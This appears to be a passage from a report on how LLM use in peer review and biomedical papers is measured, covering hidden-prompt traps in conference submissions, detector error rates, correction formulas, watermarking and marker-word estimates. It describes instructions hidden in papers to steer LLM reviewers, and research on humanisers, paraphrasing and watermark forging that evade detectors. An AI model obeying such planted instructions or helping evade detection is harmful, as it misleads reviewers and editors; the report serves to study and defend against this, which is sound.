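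A conference tests tens of thousands of reviews, so it also needs to limit the chance of making even one false accusation (the family-wise error rate). To bound this chance, Rao and colleagues count how many times phrases from the list appear across all the reviews and divide by the length of the list. If the list has 100,000 phrases and they appear 50 times in 10,000 human-written reviews, the chance of any false flag is at most 50 in 100,000, or 0.05 percent. If the count is too high, the organisers can drop common phrases or problematic reviews from the test, but only before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper.

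Requiring two phrases makes a false match far less likely. If a human review contained ten of ICML's 170,000 phrases by chance, the probability that both of the paper's phrases were among them would be about 3 in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the probability of any false flag in the whole test at 0.0001.

This guarantee doesn't cover how many LLM-written reviews the test misses. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But a reviewer could notice and delete the instruction, reword the output, or paste in only part of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues think the test may catch only the most careless cases, where a reviewer uploads the PDF and copies the answer.

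The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews at ICML, including those under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers under the ban was higher. That rate was still far below other estimates. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference, and 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM. Of the respondents under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted using an LLM in a way the policy forbade. Pangram rated only 52.2 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0 percent under the permissive policy. Some of the other 47.8 percent may not have broken the ban, since it excused inadvertent AI use through spelling and grammar checkers.

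Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones. Emi argues that reviewers must therefore be handing their judgement over to AI, because rewording alone wouldn't change the scores. But people who rely on an LLM may be more generous reviewers, and the blog post that collected the suspect reviews notes that earlier analyses had found AI reviews to be harsher. ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to its policies at random, which helps separate the effect of AI use from differences between reviewers. Kim and colleagues found almost identical average scores under the two policies, 3.31 and 3.32. The trial could have missed a small effect, since the choice of policy changed the share of human-written reviews by only 15 percentage points.

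*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. Its organisers would not discuss the details. One reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same throughout the conference, reviewers would lose the protection that random choice gives against being wrongly flagged, especially since one phrase was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Another reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, a kind of false accusation that the statistical limit doesn't cover.

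### Newer figures from 2026

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, required authors to write their 2026 submissions substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 28.2 percent of these submissions nevertheless got Pangram's maximum AI score of 100 percent, up from 8.2 percent in 2025. The organisers rejected 178 papers outright and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the policy.

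A score of 100 percent means that Pangram flagged every window of roughly 300 words, though a flagged window can contain some human writing. When the organisers shrank the windows to about 100 words, only 2.2 percent of the papers still scored 100 percent. Smaller windows also make the detector less sensitive, and none of ten test papers written by ChatGPT reached 100 percent with them.

The newest evidence on reviews comes from ICLR 2027. Gusev, who had AI agents write all of the study's code and text, examined whether reviewers of the same paper raise the same criticisms. An LLM listed the problems in each review and matched them across reviews. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. For example, if one review lists six problems, another lists eight, and they share two, the overlap is a third. The average overlap rose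 from 12.0 percent at ICLR 2026 to 21.3 percent at ICLR 2027.

The overlap between pairs of reviews rose by 9.3 percentage points overall, but by only 3.7 points among pairs that MELD did not flag. This suggests that LLM use accounts for much of the increase, although Gusev does not claim to have shown cause and effect. A third review of a paper now adds 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12 a year earlier. Gusev also cites a sign of LLM use that doesn't depend on style. LLM reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, and in a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from appendices rose from 11.3 percent in 2026 to 27.6 percent in 2027.

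## How far text detectors can be trusted

How accurate a detector needs to be depends on its use. An editor who accuses an author of using AI has to be right about that author. A researcher who only wants the AI share of a whole journal can tolerate many mistakes, as long as they know how often the detector makes them and can correct the total.

### Correcting a share for the detector's errors

A detector flags the AI texts that it catches and the human texts that it mistakes for AI, so:

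flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The formula works for any test with two outcomes, including detectors for code. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have had an infection when the blood test is imperfect. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) calls it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

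Pangram labelled 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent flagged that share of a collection, the true share would be about 23 percent (20.99/89.99) with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, and about 19 percent (16/85) with a rate of 5 percent. A 500-fold increase in the false positive rate thus changes the estimate by only about 4.5 percentage points. Sensitivity matters more here, because if it were 65 percent, about what a small version of EditLens achieved on one collection of reviews, the true share would be about 32 percent with the lower false positive rate.

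The false positive rate matters much more when AI text is rare. If the same detector flags 1 percent of a collection and never flags human text, the true share is 1.1 percent. A false positive rate of 0.5 percent cuts that to 0.5/89.5, or 0.56 percent. If the false positive rate is 1 percent, the estimate is zero, and at higher rates it is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies the formula to police crash reports, warns that uncertainty about false positives matters more than anything else in such cases.

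The uncertainty in a detector's false positive rate is often large. A detector that makes no mistakes on a sample of human texts could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 3 divided by the sample size. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, but their actual rates could still be as high as 1.5 percent. If a detector with that rate flagged 1 percent of a collection, every flag could be a false positive.

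The correction doesn't help anyone accuse individuals. If a detector with a 0.5 percent false positive rate flags 100 of 10,000 papers, about 50 of those 100 are human-written. The formula removes those 50 from the estimate but can't identify them. Even at the 5 percent rate that barely changed the ICLR estimate, about 400 of every 2,100 people flagged would be innocent.

### Independent tests of detectors

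*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four LLMs. The passages ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of about 970, and none came from scientific papers.

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on passages of about 500 words, a third of them scientific. The human passages were written by 99 people before ChatGPT was released. Three recent LLMs wrote the AI passages, either from a short prompt or after reading five passages by one of the human writers and being told to imitate that writer's style.

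| Test | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Human text flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Jabarian and Imas | AI text missed, by LLM | 1–3% | 0.3–3% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Epoch AI | AI text missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI | AI text missed, imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Epoch AI | AI text missed, scientific imitation | 25% | 24% | 29% |

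Jabarian and Imas calculated their figures with a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1. They also report lower error rates with a separate cut-off for each genre, but they chose those cut-offs using the test passages themselves. Pangram's best cut-off ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and finding such values requires a large set of texts of known origin.

The last row matters most for measuring scientific work because a researcher can easily give an LLM earlier papers and ask it to match their style. Detectors would then miss about a quarter of the resulting passages. However, each figure in that row is based on only 99 passages, and nobody knows how many researchers use LLMs this way.

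Detectors also do worse on short texts. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of the human text in a genre, and that GPTZero missed up to 44 percent of the AI text in one combination of genre and LLM. They recommend that users choose the highest false positive rate they can accept and set the cut-off to meet it. With false positives limited to 0.5 percent, Pangram missed less than 0.4 percent of AI passages. GPTZero missed all of them, because its scores cluster so tightly that no useful cut-off met the limit.

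*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an LLM wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram missed under 3 percent and GPTZero missed about 15 percent.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8 percent of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3 percent. These rates are higher than the rates per essay because each extra essay is another chance of a false flag. They also depend on using strict labels, since counting GPTZero's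 "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI raised its error rate per essay tenfold.

Two detectors with low false positive rates can still give different estimates of the share of AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram labelled as AI. Pangram therefore labelled 50 percent of the sample as AI, compared with 40 percent for GPTZero.

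Free, open detectors are much less reliable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. At their standard settings, four detectors flagged more than 99 percent of the manuscripts as AI-written and two others flagged 93 and 88 percent, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Because detectors differ this much, readers can hardly judge a study's results if they know only that it used "an AI detector".

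### Polished, paraphrased and humanised text

Detectors have the most trouble with text that both a person and an LLM worked on. Karr and colleagues had an LLM improve the prose of the human abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. The prompt allowed more than grammar fixes, so these flags are errors only if "AI text" excludes human work that an LLM has reworded.

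This choice can determine the measured share. If people wrote every abstract in a field but had an LLM revise half of them in this way, Pangram would flag about 32 percent of the abstracts. The correction formula would not help unless the measurer had already decided how to count polished text. The same problem occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai flagged 8 percent of human-written articles, but 88 percent after certain LLMs had lightly polished them.

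Paraphrasing can also hide LLM-written text from detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a second model paraphrase AI text several times. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the sensitivity of one OpenAI detector fell from 100 to 60 percent. Human raters judged that about 70 percent of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

Companies now sell "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, made GPTZero miss between 26 and 77 percent of AI passages, depending on the genre and LLM, while Pangram never missed more than 5 percent. But when Karr and colleagues used another humaniser, Undetectable AI, both detectors missed at least 96 percent. Pangram's training may have included StealthGPT's output but not Undetectable AI's. Karr and colleagues didn't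 check whether the humanised abstracts were still scientifically accurate, which would matter to an author planning to publish one.

If a third of AI-written papers went through a humaniser that always evaded detection, a detector's sensitivity would fall from 90 percent to 60 percent. A flagged share of 21 percent would then imply that 35 percent of papers were AI-written.

Some changes to a human-written text make detectors mistake it for AI text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) sets open detectors to flag 1 percent of human documents and then alters those documents. Paraphrasing raised the rate to 14 percent for Binoculars and to 20 percent for a version of Fast-DetectGPT. Adding invisible characters raised it to 98 percent for one simple detector. Text extracted from PDFs may contain stray characters, so researchers should clean it before running a detector.

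### Bias against non-native English writers

Many people associate detectors with a bias against non-native English writers. The best-known evidence comes from Liang et al. (2023), who ran seven detectors on 91 essays Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and 5.1 percent of the American ones. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still cited this study.

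The 2023 study attributed the errors to perplexity, a measure of how poorly an LLM predicts each next word. LLM prose and prose with a limited vocabulary both tend to have low perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which describes the study, reports that the detectors flagged significantly fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT revised their word choices to sound more native.

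Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (*Different Time, Different Language*, 2026) ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, which flagged 23.1 percent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap was smaller but still large, and perplexity didn't explain it, since Plagramme's scores on these essays were almost unrelated to their perplexity. In Czech, they found no systematic bias in any of the three detectors they tried. Texts by non-native Czech writers had higher perplexity than those by native writers, probably because they contained more grammatical errors.

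Isley and colleagues provide a better test for current purposes because their applicants answered largely the same questions for the same programme. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Text length may partly explain this. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words.

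The leading commercial detectors probably have little bias against non-native writers on English texts of a few hundred words or more. Non-native writers may still be accused more often because more of them use AI. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3 percent of international applicants and 38.6 percent of domestic ones.

### A theoretical limit and a reply

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will become harder as LLMs improve. Their argument concerns a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They prove that for any detector:

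AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between AI text and human text. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the LLM writes exactly as people do, and 1 if the LLM and people never produce the same text.

The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the highest sensitivity allowed at each rate gives the formula.

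If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC for a detector is 0.68. If TV is 0.5, it is 0.875. Accusing individuals requires a much higher TV. For example, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

The prediction that detection will get harder also requires the total variation distance (TV) between human and LLM text to shrink as LLMs improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger versions of the 2019 model GPT-2 came closer to human text, but they could measure this only crudely, by reducing the whole vocabulary to five categories. Epoch AI's results suggest that how people use an LLM matters at least as much as how advanced it is. Detectors caught nearly everything that 2026 models wrote from a short prompt, but missed many imitations of scientists' writing.

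Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing depends on how much text the detector sees. If the two differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

Suppose some feature of style appears in 50 percent of human sentences and 60 percent of AI sentences, independently of the other sentences. A single sentence is almost no evidence of whether AI wrote a text. With 100 sentences, a detector that flags any text where the feature appears at least 55 times would catch about 87 percent of AI texts and wrongly flag about 18 percent of human ones. With 500 sentences and a cut-off of 275, it would catch 99 percent and wrongly flag between 1 and 2 percent.

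This reasoning assumes that all the sentences come from the same source, which is false if an author mixes AI paragraphs with their own. It also describes the best possible detector, which would require exact knowledge of how people and LLMs write. The limit is therefore a serious problem for judging a single abstract, but much less serious for estimating the AI share of a collection with millions of sentences.

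### How error rates drift

The correction formula assumes that a detector's error rates in testing also hold for the texts being measured, but they may not if those texts come from a different LLM. Al Ali and colleagues found that the detector Plagramme missed 1 percent of Czech texts by GPT-4o mini but 35 percent of those by Llama 3.1, perhaps because Plagramme's developers had not trained it on Llama's output.

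Drift in a detector's sensitivity can completely hide a trend. If AI's true share of papers rises from 20 to 30 percent while the detector's sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 percent, the detector flags 18 percent of papers both times, not counting false positives.

Human writing changes too, so flags on recent texts are hard to interpret. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 15 percent of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2 percent in chemistry to 27 percent in theology. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so a longstanding tendency to misclassify theologians' prose can't explain the high rate in theology. But the test can't separate AI use from changes in how theologians write.

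Companies can update their detectors without notice, so a published error rate may describe a version that no longer exists. Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to go out of date and call for routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks. Anyone measuring a trend should at least use the same version of a detector on every year's texts and test it on output from each year's LLMs.

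### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output. In the scheme Sadasivan and colleagues describe, the software uses each word to make a seemingly random split of the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the LLM favours green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using 140 or more is below one in ten million. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated, and it depends little on the writer's style.

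Watermarking works only if all the major model makers adopt it, since people could otherwise avoid it by switching to another LLM. The makers also have to let others check for the watermark without revealing enough for people to forge it. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out much of one watermark by querying the model repeatedly, and could then write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. Even an unremovable watermark would not distinguish a paper that an LLM wrote from one that it only reworded, because the LLM chose the final words in both.

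## Biomedical papers in 2025: why one study finds 12 percent and another 89

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that authors used an LLM in writing 89 percent of the biomedical papers published in December 2025. Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, found AI-written passages in 12.4 percent of papers from 2025. Both figures could be roughly right, because the higher one can include papers in which an LLM changed a few words, while the lower one includes only papers with a passage that a detector classes as AI-written.

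### The excess-vocabulary method

The 89 percent figure builds on a method from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, which Kobak and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They took the idea from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

Kobak and colleagues did the same for words, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to get the expected share for 2024. A word's excess is its actual 2024 share minus the expected share.

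The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If LLMs caused the whole excess, they processed at least 5.2 percent of the abstracts. The true share is probably much higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and many abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

The kind of word that became more common suggests that LLMs were the cause. In earlier years, the words that appeared much more often than expected were mostly about subject matter, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "lockdown" during the pandemic. In 2024, almost all of them were style words, which could appear in a paper on any topic. The team found 379 of these style words, including "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. No new disease or research topic would explain that increase.

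A group of words gives a higher lower bound than a single word. Adding up the excesses for each word would count some abstracts several times, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from the group. They did this for two groups with no words in common. The excess was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within". The average of the two is the estimate of at least 13.5 percent for 2024.

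The bound was about 5 percent for papers from the United Kingdom, 20 percent for those from China and 41 percent for Chinese papers in computational fields. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share for biomedicine as a whole was closer to 41 percent, since some authors may use LLMs just as often as others but be better at removing the telltale words.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

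Holzwarth and colleagues applied the idea to full papers. They used 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and kept only those in English with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They fitted the trend line to five years (2018 to 2022) instead of two.

Their main change was to the formula. They start from the mixture equation that Liang and colleagues used for arXiv, with β as the share of papers written with some LLM help. Solving it requires the LLM share, meaning the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain a given word. Instead of estimating this from sample texts by an LLM, Holzwarth and colleagues use the fact that it can't exceed 100 percent, which gives:

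β ≥ (observed share − human share) / (1 − human share)

The observed share is the fraction of all papers that contain the word, and the human share is the fraction the trend line predicts without LLMs.

In December 2025, for example, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", while the trend line predicted 33 percent. The old method would put the lower bound at the difference, 17 percent. But an LLM can add "these" only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise lack it, so the new bound is 17/67, or 25 percent.

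This is still only a lower bound, because many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain "these". With a large enough group of words, almost every LLM-assisted paper will contain at least one of them, so the LLM share is close to 100 percent and the lower bound is close to β itself. But most human papers will also contain at least one of the words, which leaves few papers to measure with. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate.

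They tested this on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But they gave the method the correct human rates and had every LLM text use the marker words at the full LLM rate, so they didn't test what happens if the trend line is wrong or if an LLM edits only a paragraph.

### What the estimate depends on

The method in effect counts papers that contain no marker words. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a group of 251 marker words. In 2022, 17 percent of papers contained none of them, compared with 5 percent in 2025. If the share would have stayed at 17 percent without LLMs, then LLMs added a marker word to 12 of every 17 papers that would otherwise have had none, or 71 percent. The published estimate for this group, which accounts for the earlier trend, is 68 percent.

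The calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that researchers who wrote without marker words were no more likely than others to start using LLMs. In 2022, 21 percent of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers lacked marker words, compared with 8 percent from other countries. The method puts LLM use in 2025 at 72 percent in the first group and 37 percent in the second. The first group therefore has too much influence on the combined estimate of 68 percent. Weighting the two groups by their number of papers lowers it to about 61 percent. The same bias probably affects the 89 percent figure, which uses more marker words and so depends on even fewer papers.

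Surveys suggest the estimates are at least plausible. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of respondents used LLMs for help with writing. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series on AI in biology, reports a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in which 44.6 percent said they used AI every time or nearly every time they polished a paper. Surveys count people, though, and most papers have several authors. If two authors worked on each text and each independently had a 45 percent chance of using an LLM, about 70 percent of papers would involve LLM use.

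### The figures of 77 and 89 percent

Some early news reports gave a figure of over 70 percent, which comes from the same study. *Study Finds Over 70% of English Biomedical Papers Use AI-Assisted Writing* estimates the share at 19 percent in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and about 77 percent for all of 2025. The 89 percent covers only December 2025.

The share also depends on which part of a paper is examined:

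| Part of the paper | Whole part, all of 2025 | Whole part, December 2025 | 255-word extract, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 77% | 89% | 40% |

In a longer section, authors have more chances to use an LLM, and the LLM has more chances to produce a marker word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore also took a random extract of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each part of the paper. In these extracts, LLM use was about twice as common in discussions as in methods sections. The estimate for the full paper fell from 89 to 40 percent. Most papers may therefore have involved an LLM somewhere, even though most passages showed no sign of one.

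*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, by Liu, He and colleagues (2025), estimates the share of AI-generated sentences in the main narrative sections, such as the introduction and discussion, of papers from the same archive. Between 2021 and 2024, this share rose from 4 to 20 percent in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 6 to 17 percent in papers from English-speaking ones. The 2021 figures must be false positives, so the real increase was 11 to 16 percentage points. If LLMs helped with about half of the papers in 2024, they wrote or reworded roughly a fifth to a third of the sentences in those papers' narrative sections.

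### The detector study

One study used the Pangram detector on 5,077 papers published in 2025 in 13 well-known journals, including *Nature*, *Cell* and *Nucleic Acids Research*. It left out methods sections, figure legends and references. Pangram scored overlapping windows of several hundred words, and the study counted a paper if at least one window was classed as AI-generated. About 630 papers, or 12 percent, met that threshold.

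In a negative control of 1,000 papers from 2021, Pangram classed every paper as fully human-written. The false positive rate per paper is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, too low to explain much of the 12.4 percent.

As a positive control, She removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten human-written papers and had LLMs write a replacement after reading the rest of the paper. Pangram classed every replacement by three of the models as fully AI-generated. It gave that label to only seven of the ten abstracts by a fourth model, GPT-5.1, which had come out too recently for Pangram to have trained on it fully. The study had no control in which an LLM polished human text, although this is probably the most common way researchers use LLMs in their writing.

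Most of the flagged papers had only a few AI passages in otherwise human text. In the most selective journals, these passages were almost always near the end, in the conclusion or the limitations section. Holzwarth and colleagues likewise found the most LLM use in discussion sections.

Six papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated. She then checked 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors, and Pangram classed only two as fully human-written. Random detector errors wouldn't cluster this way, so the flags probably reflect real differences in how laboratories write.

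Pangram found almost no AI text in papers from 2022 to 2024. She attributes this to publishing delays, since a paper may appear a year or more after it was written. But the papers in PubMed Central had similar delays, and Holzwarth and colleagues still estimated 52 percent for 2024. If both results are right, most LLM use in the papers published that year was too light for Pangram to flag.

### The Dimensions estimate for 2024

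Andrew Gray of University College London also reports a low figure in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*. Gray searched the full text of articles in Dimensions, a database that covers all academic fields, and estimated that LLMs were involved in just over 10 percent of articles published in 2024.

Gray also compares actual word use with a forecast, but deliberately sets the forecast high. For each group of words, he took the fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 and assumed it would continue for two more years. He therefore expected about 849,000 articles from 2024 to contain at least two of eight marker words, such as "additionally", "crucial" and "pivotal". About 1,580,000 did, and the surplus is 12.2 percent of all articles that year. As a control, Gray ran the same calculation for articles with at least two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow",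 and found no surplus.

To check that the result was plausible, Gray collected earlier estimates. Apart from those for computer science, they include:

| Period | Papers | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | Articles in all fields, full text (Dimensions) | 1.2–1.6% |
| To August 2023 | Preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv | 12.6% |
| To September 2024 | Nature portfolio journals | Up to 9% |
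| All of 2024 | Biomedical abstracts (PubMed) | At least 13.5% |
| All of 2024 | Articles in several databases, full text | Up to about 16% |

Gray notes that shares tend to be higher in later papers and in preprints, which appear sooner after being written. But several of these figures, including Gray's, are lower bounds.

About 33 percent of articles in 2024 were expected to contain "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable", and about 44 percent did, which gives Gray a surplus of 11.2 percentage points. The formula from Holzwarth and colleagues divides this surplus by the 67 percent of articles expected to lack all three words. That raises the estimate to about 17 percent, which is still far below 52 percent. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from using three words instead of hundreds, since many LLM-assisted papers contain none of the three. Gray also includes the humanities,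 where marker words have increased much less than in the sciences.

The same holds for abstracts, where the new method gives 31 percent for 2024 and the earlier one gave 13.5 percent. In 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report, Kobak attributes the increase to the more sensitive method. But the samples also differ, because the newer one includes only open-access papers with the four standard sections.

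### Reconciling 12 and 89

The dates explain only a small part of the gap. The papers in She's sample come from all of 2025, so the 12 percent should be compared with the other study's 77 percent rather than its 89. Leaving out methods sections can't explain much either, because She included discussion sections, and the other study found 68 percent for those alone.

The mix of countries also matters less than one might expect, since the gap is large within each country:

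| Country | Holzwarth and colleagues, 2025 | She, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 32% |
| China | 82% | 26% |
| United States | 39% | 7.4% |

Holzwarth and colleagues assign a paper to the first author's country and She assigns it to the senior author's, but the two authors are usually from the same country. The two methods rank the countries in the same order, which suggests that both are detecting real LLM use.

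The choice of journals probably matters more. The 13 journals in She's sample are mostly selective, while PubMed Central has thousands of papers from journals that accept a much larger share of submissions. In 2024, the lower bound from Kobak and colleagues was 7 percent for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and 10 percent for the Nature family of journals, compared with 13.5 percent overall. If the same proportions held in 2025, the 77 percent would fall to between 40 and 57 percent for journals like She's. This crude adjustment still leaves a gap of roughly 30 to 45 percentage points.

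Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the threshold. An LLM that corrects a paper's English may add several marker words without producing any passage that Pangram classes as AI-generated. The polishing must usually be light, though. When Karr and colleagues had an LLM improve the prose of human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent of them. If authors had polished three-quarters of all papers that heavily and left the output unedited, She's estimate should have been far above 12 percent. Some authors may also rewrite AI text until Pangram no longer flags it. That would fit She's finding that intermediate scores were more common in 2025 than in earlier years.

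The marker-word estimate would also be too high if people are starting to use LLM vocabulary in their own writing. The method is especially sensitive to this because so few papers lack marker words. The share of papers with at least one word from the group of 251 rose from 83 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2025. If the share among papers written without an LLM had risen to 90 percent, the estimate of LLM use would be 50 percent instead of about 70. That share would have had to reach 94 percent for the estimate to fall to She's 12 percent.

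Such a large change in three years seems unlikely without direct LLM use, particularly as some authors now avoid the best-known marker words, which lowers the estimate. The tendency of marker words to appear in the same papers is also evidence. In a study by Kousha and Thelwall, whose abstract is reprinted in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025), the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. People who pick up words from their reading would probably do so a few at a time, whereas an LLM can add many at once. But someone who reads a lot of LLM prose could come to imitate the whole style, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

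Together, the studies suggest that LLMs affected the wording of more than half of the biomedical papers published in 2025. In selective journals, perhaps one paper in eight contained a passage written mainly by AI.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to run both methods on the same papers. The marker-word method could be applied to She's 13 journals, with a trend line fitted to earlier papers from those journals. If it gave about 77 percent, the choice of journals would not explain the gap. If it gave 30 percent, the choice of journals would explain most of it.

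Measuring the effect of the threshold requires papers with a known amount of AI text. Researchers could take papers from before ChatGPT and have LLMs correct the grammar in some, reword whole sections of others and write new passages for the rest. They could then compare each method's results across the three groups. If grammar correction added marker words to most papers but Pangram flagged almost none of them, light editing could account for the gap. The test should use several LLMs, including those available when the 2025 papers were being written.

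Neither test would show how far human vocabulary has changed. Measuring that requires new papers known to have been written without an LLM, for example because the writers recorded every change to the draft. Two hundred such papers would be enough to distinguish 83 percent containing a marker word from 94 percent, since the standard error would be under three percentage points. People who volunteer to write without an LLM may also dislike its vocabulary. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting authors who normally use one and randomly choosing which of their papers they must write without it.

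## What authors disclose, and how often

Most large publishers now ask authors how they used AI, though what authors have to declare varies between publishers. In most fields, few authors declare any use.

### What authors have to declare

Publishers broadly agree that an AI system can't be an author and that people are responsible for everything in a paper, but they disagree about language editing.

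Elsevier announced its current rules on 18 August 2026, in Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026). Authors must declare which tool they used and for what purpose, and Elsevier prints the declaration with the article. The full policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, exempts "basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation" but not substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation. Authors who used AI in the research itself, for example to write code, describe that in the methods section.

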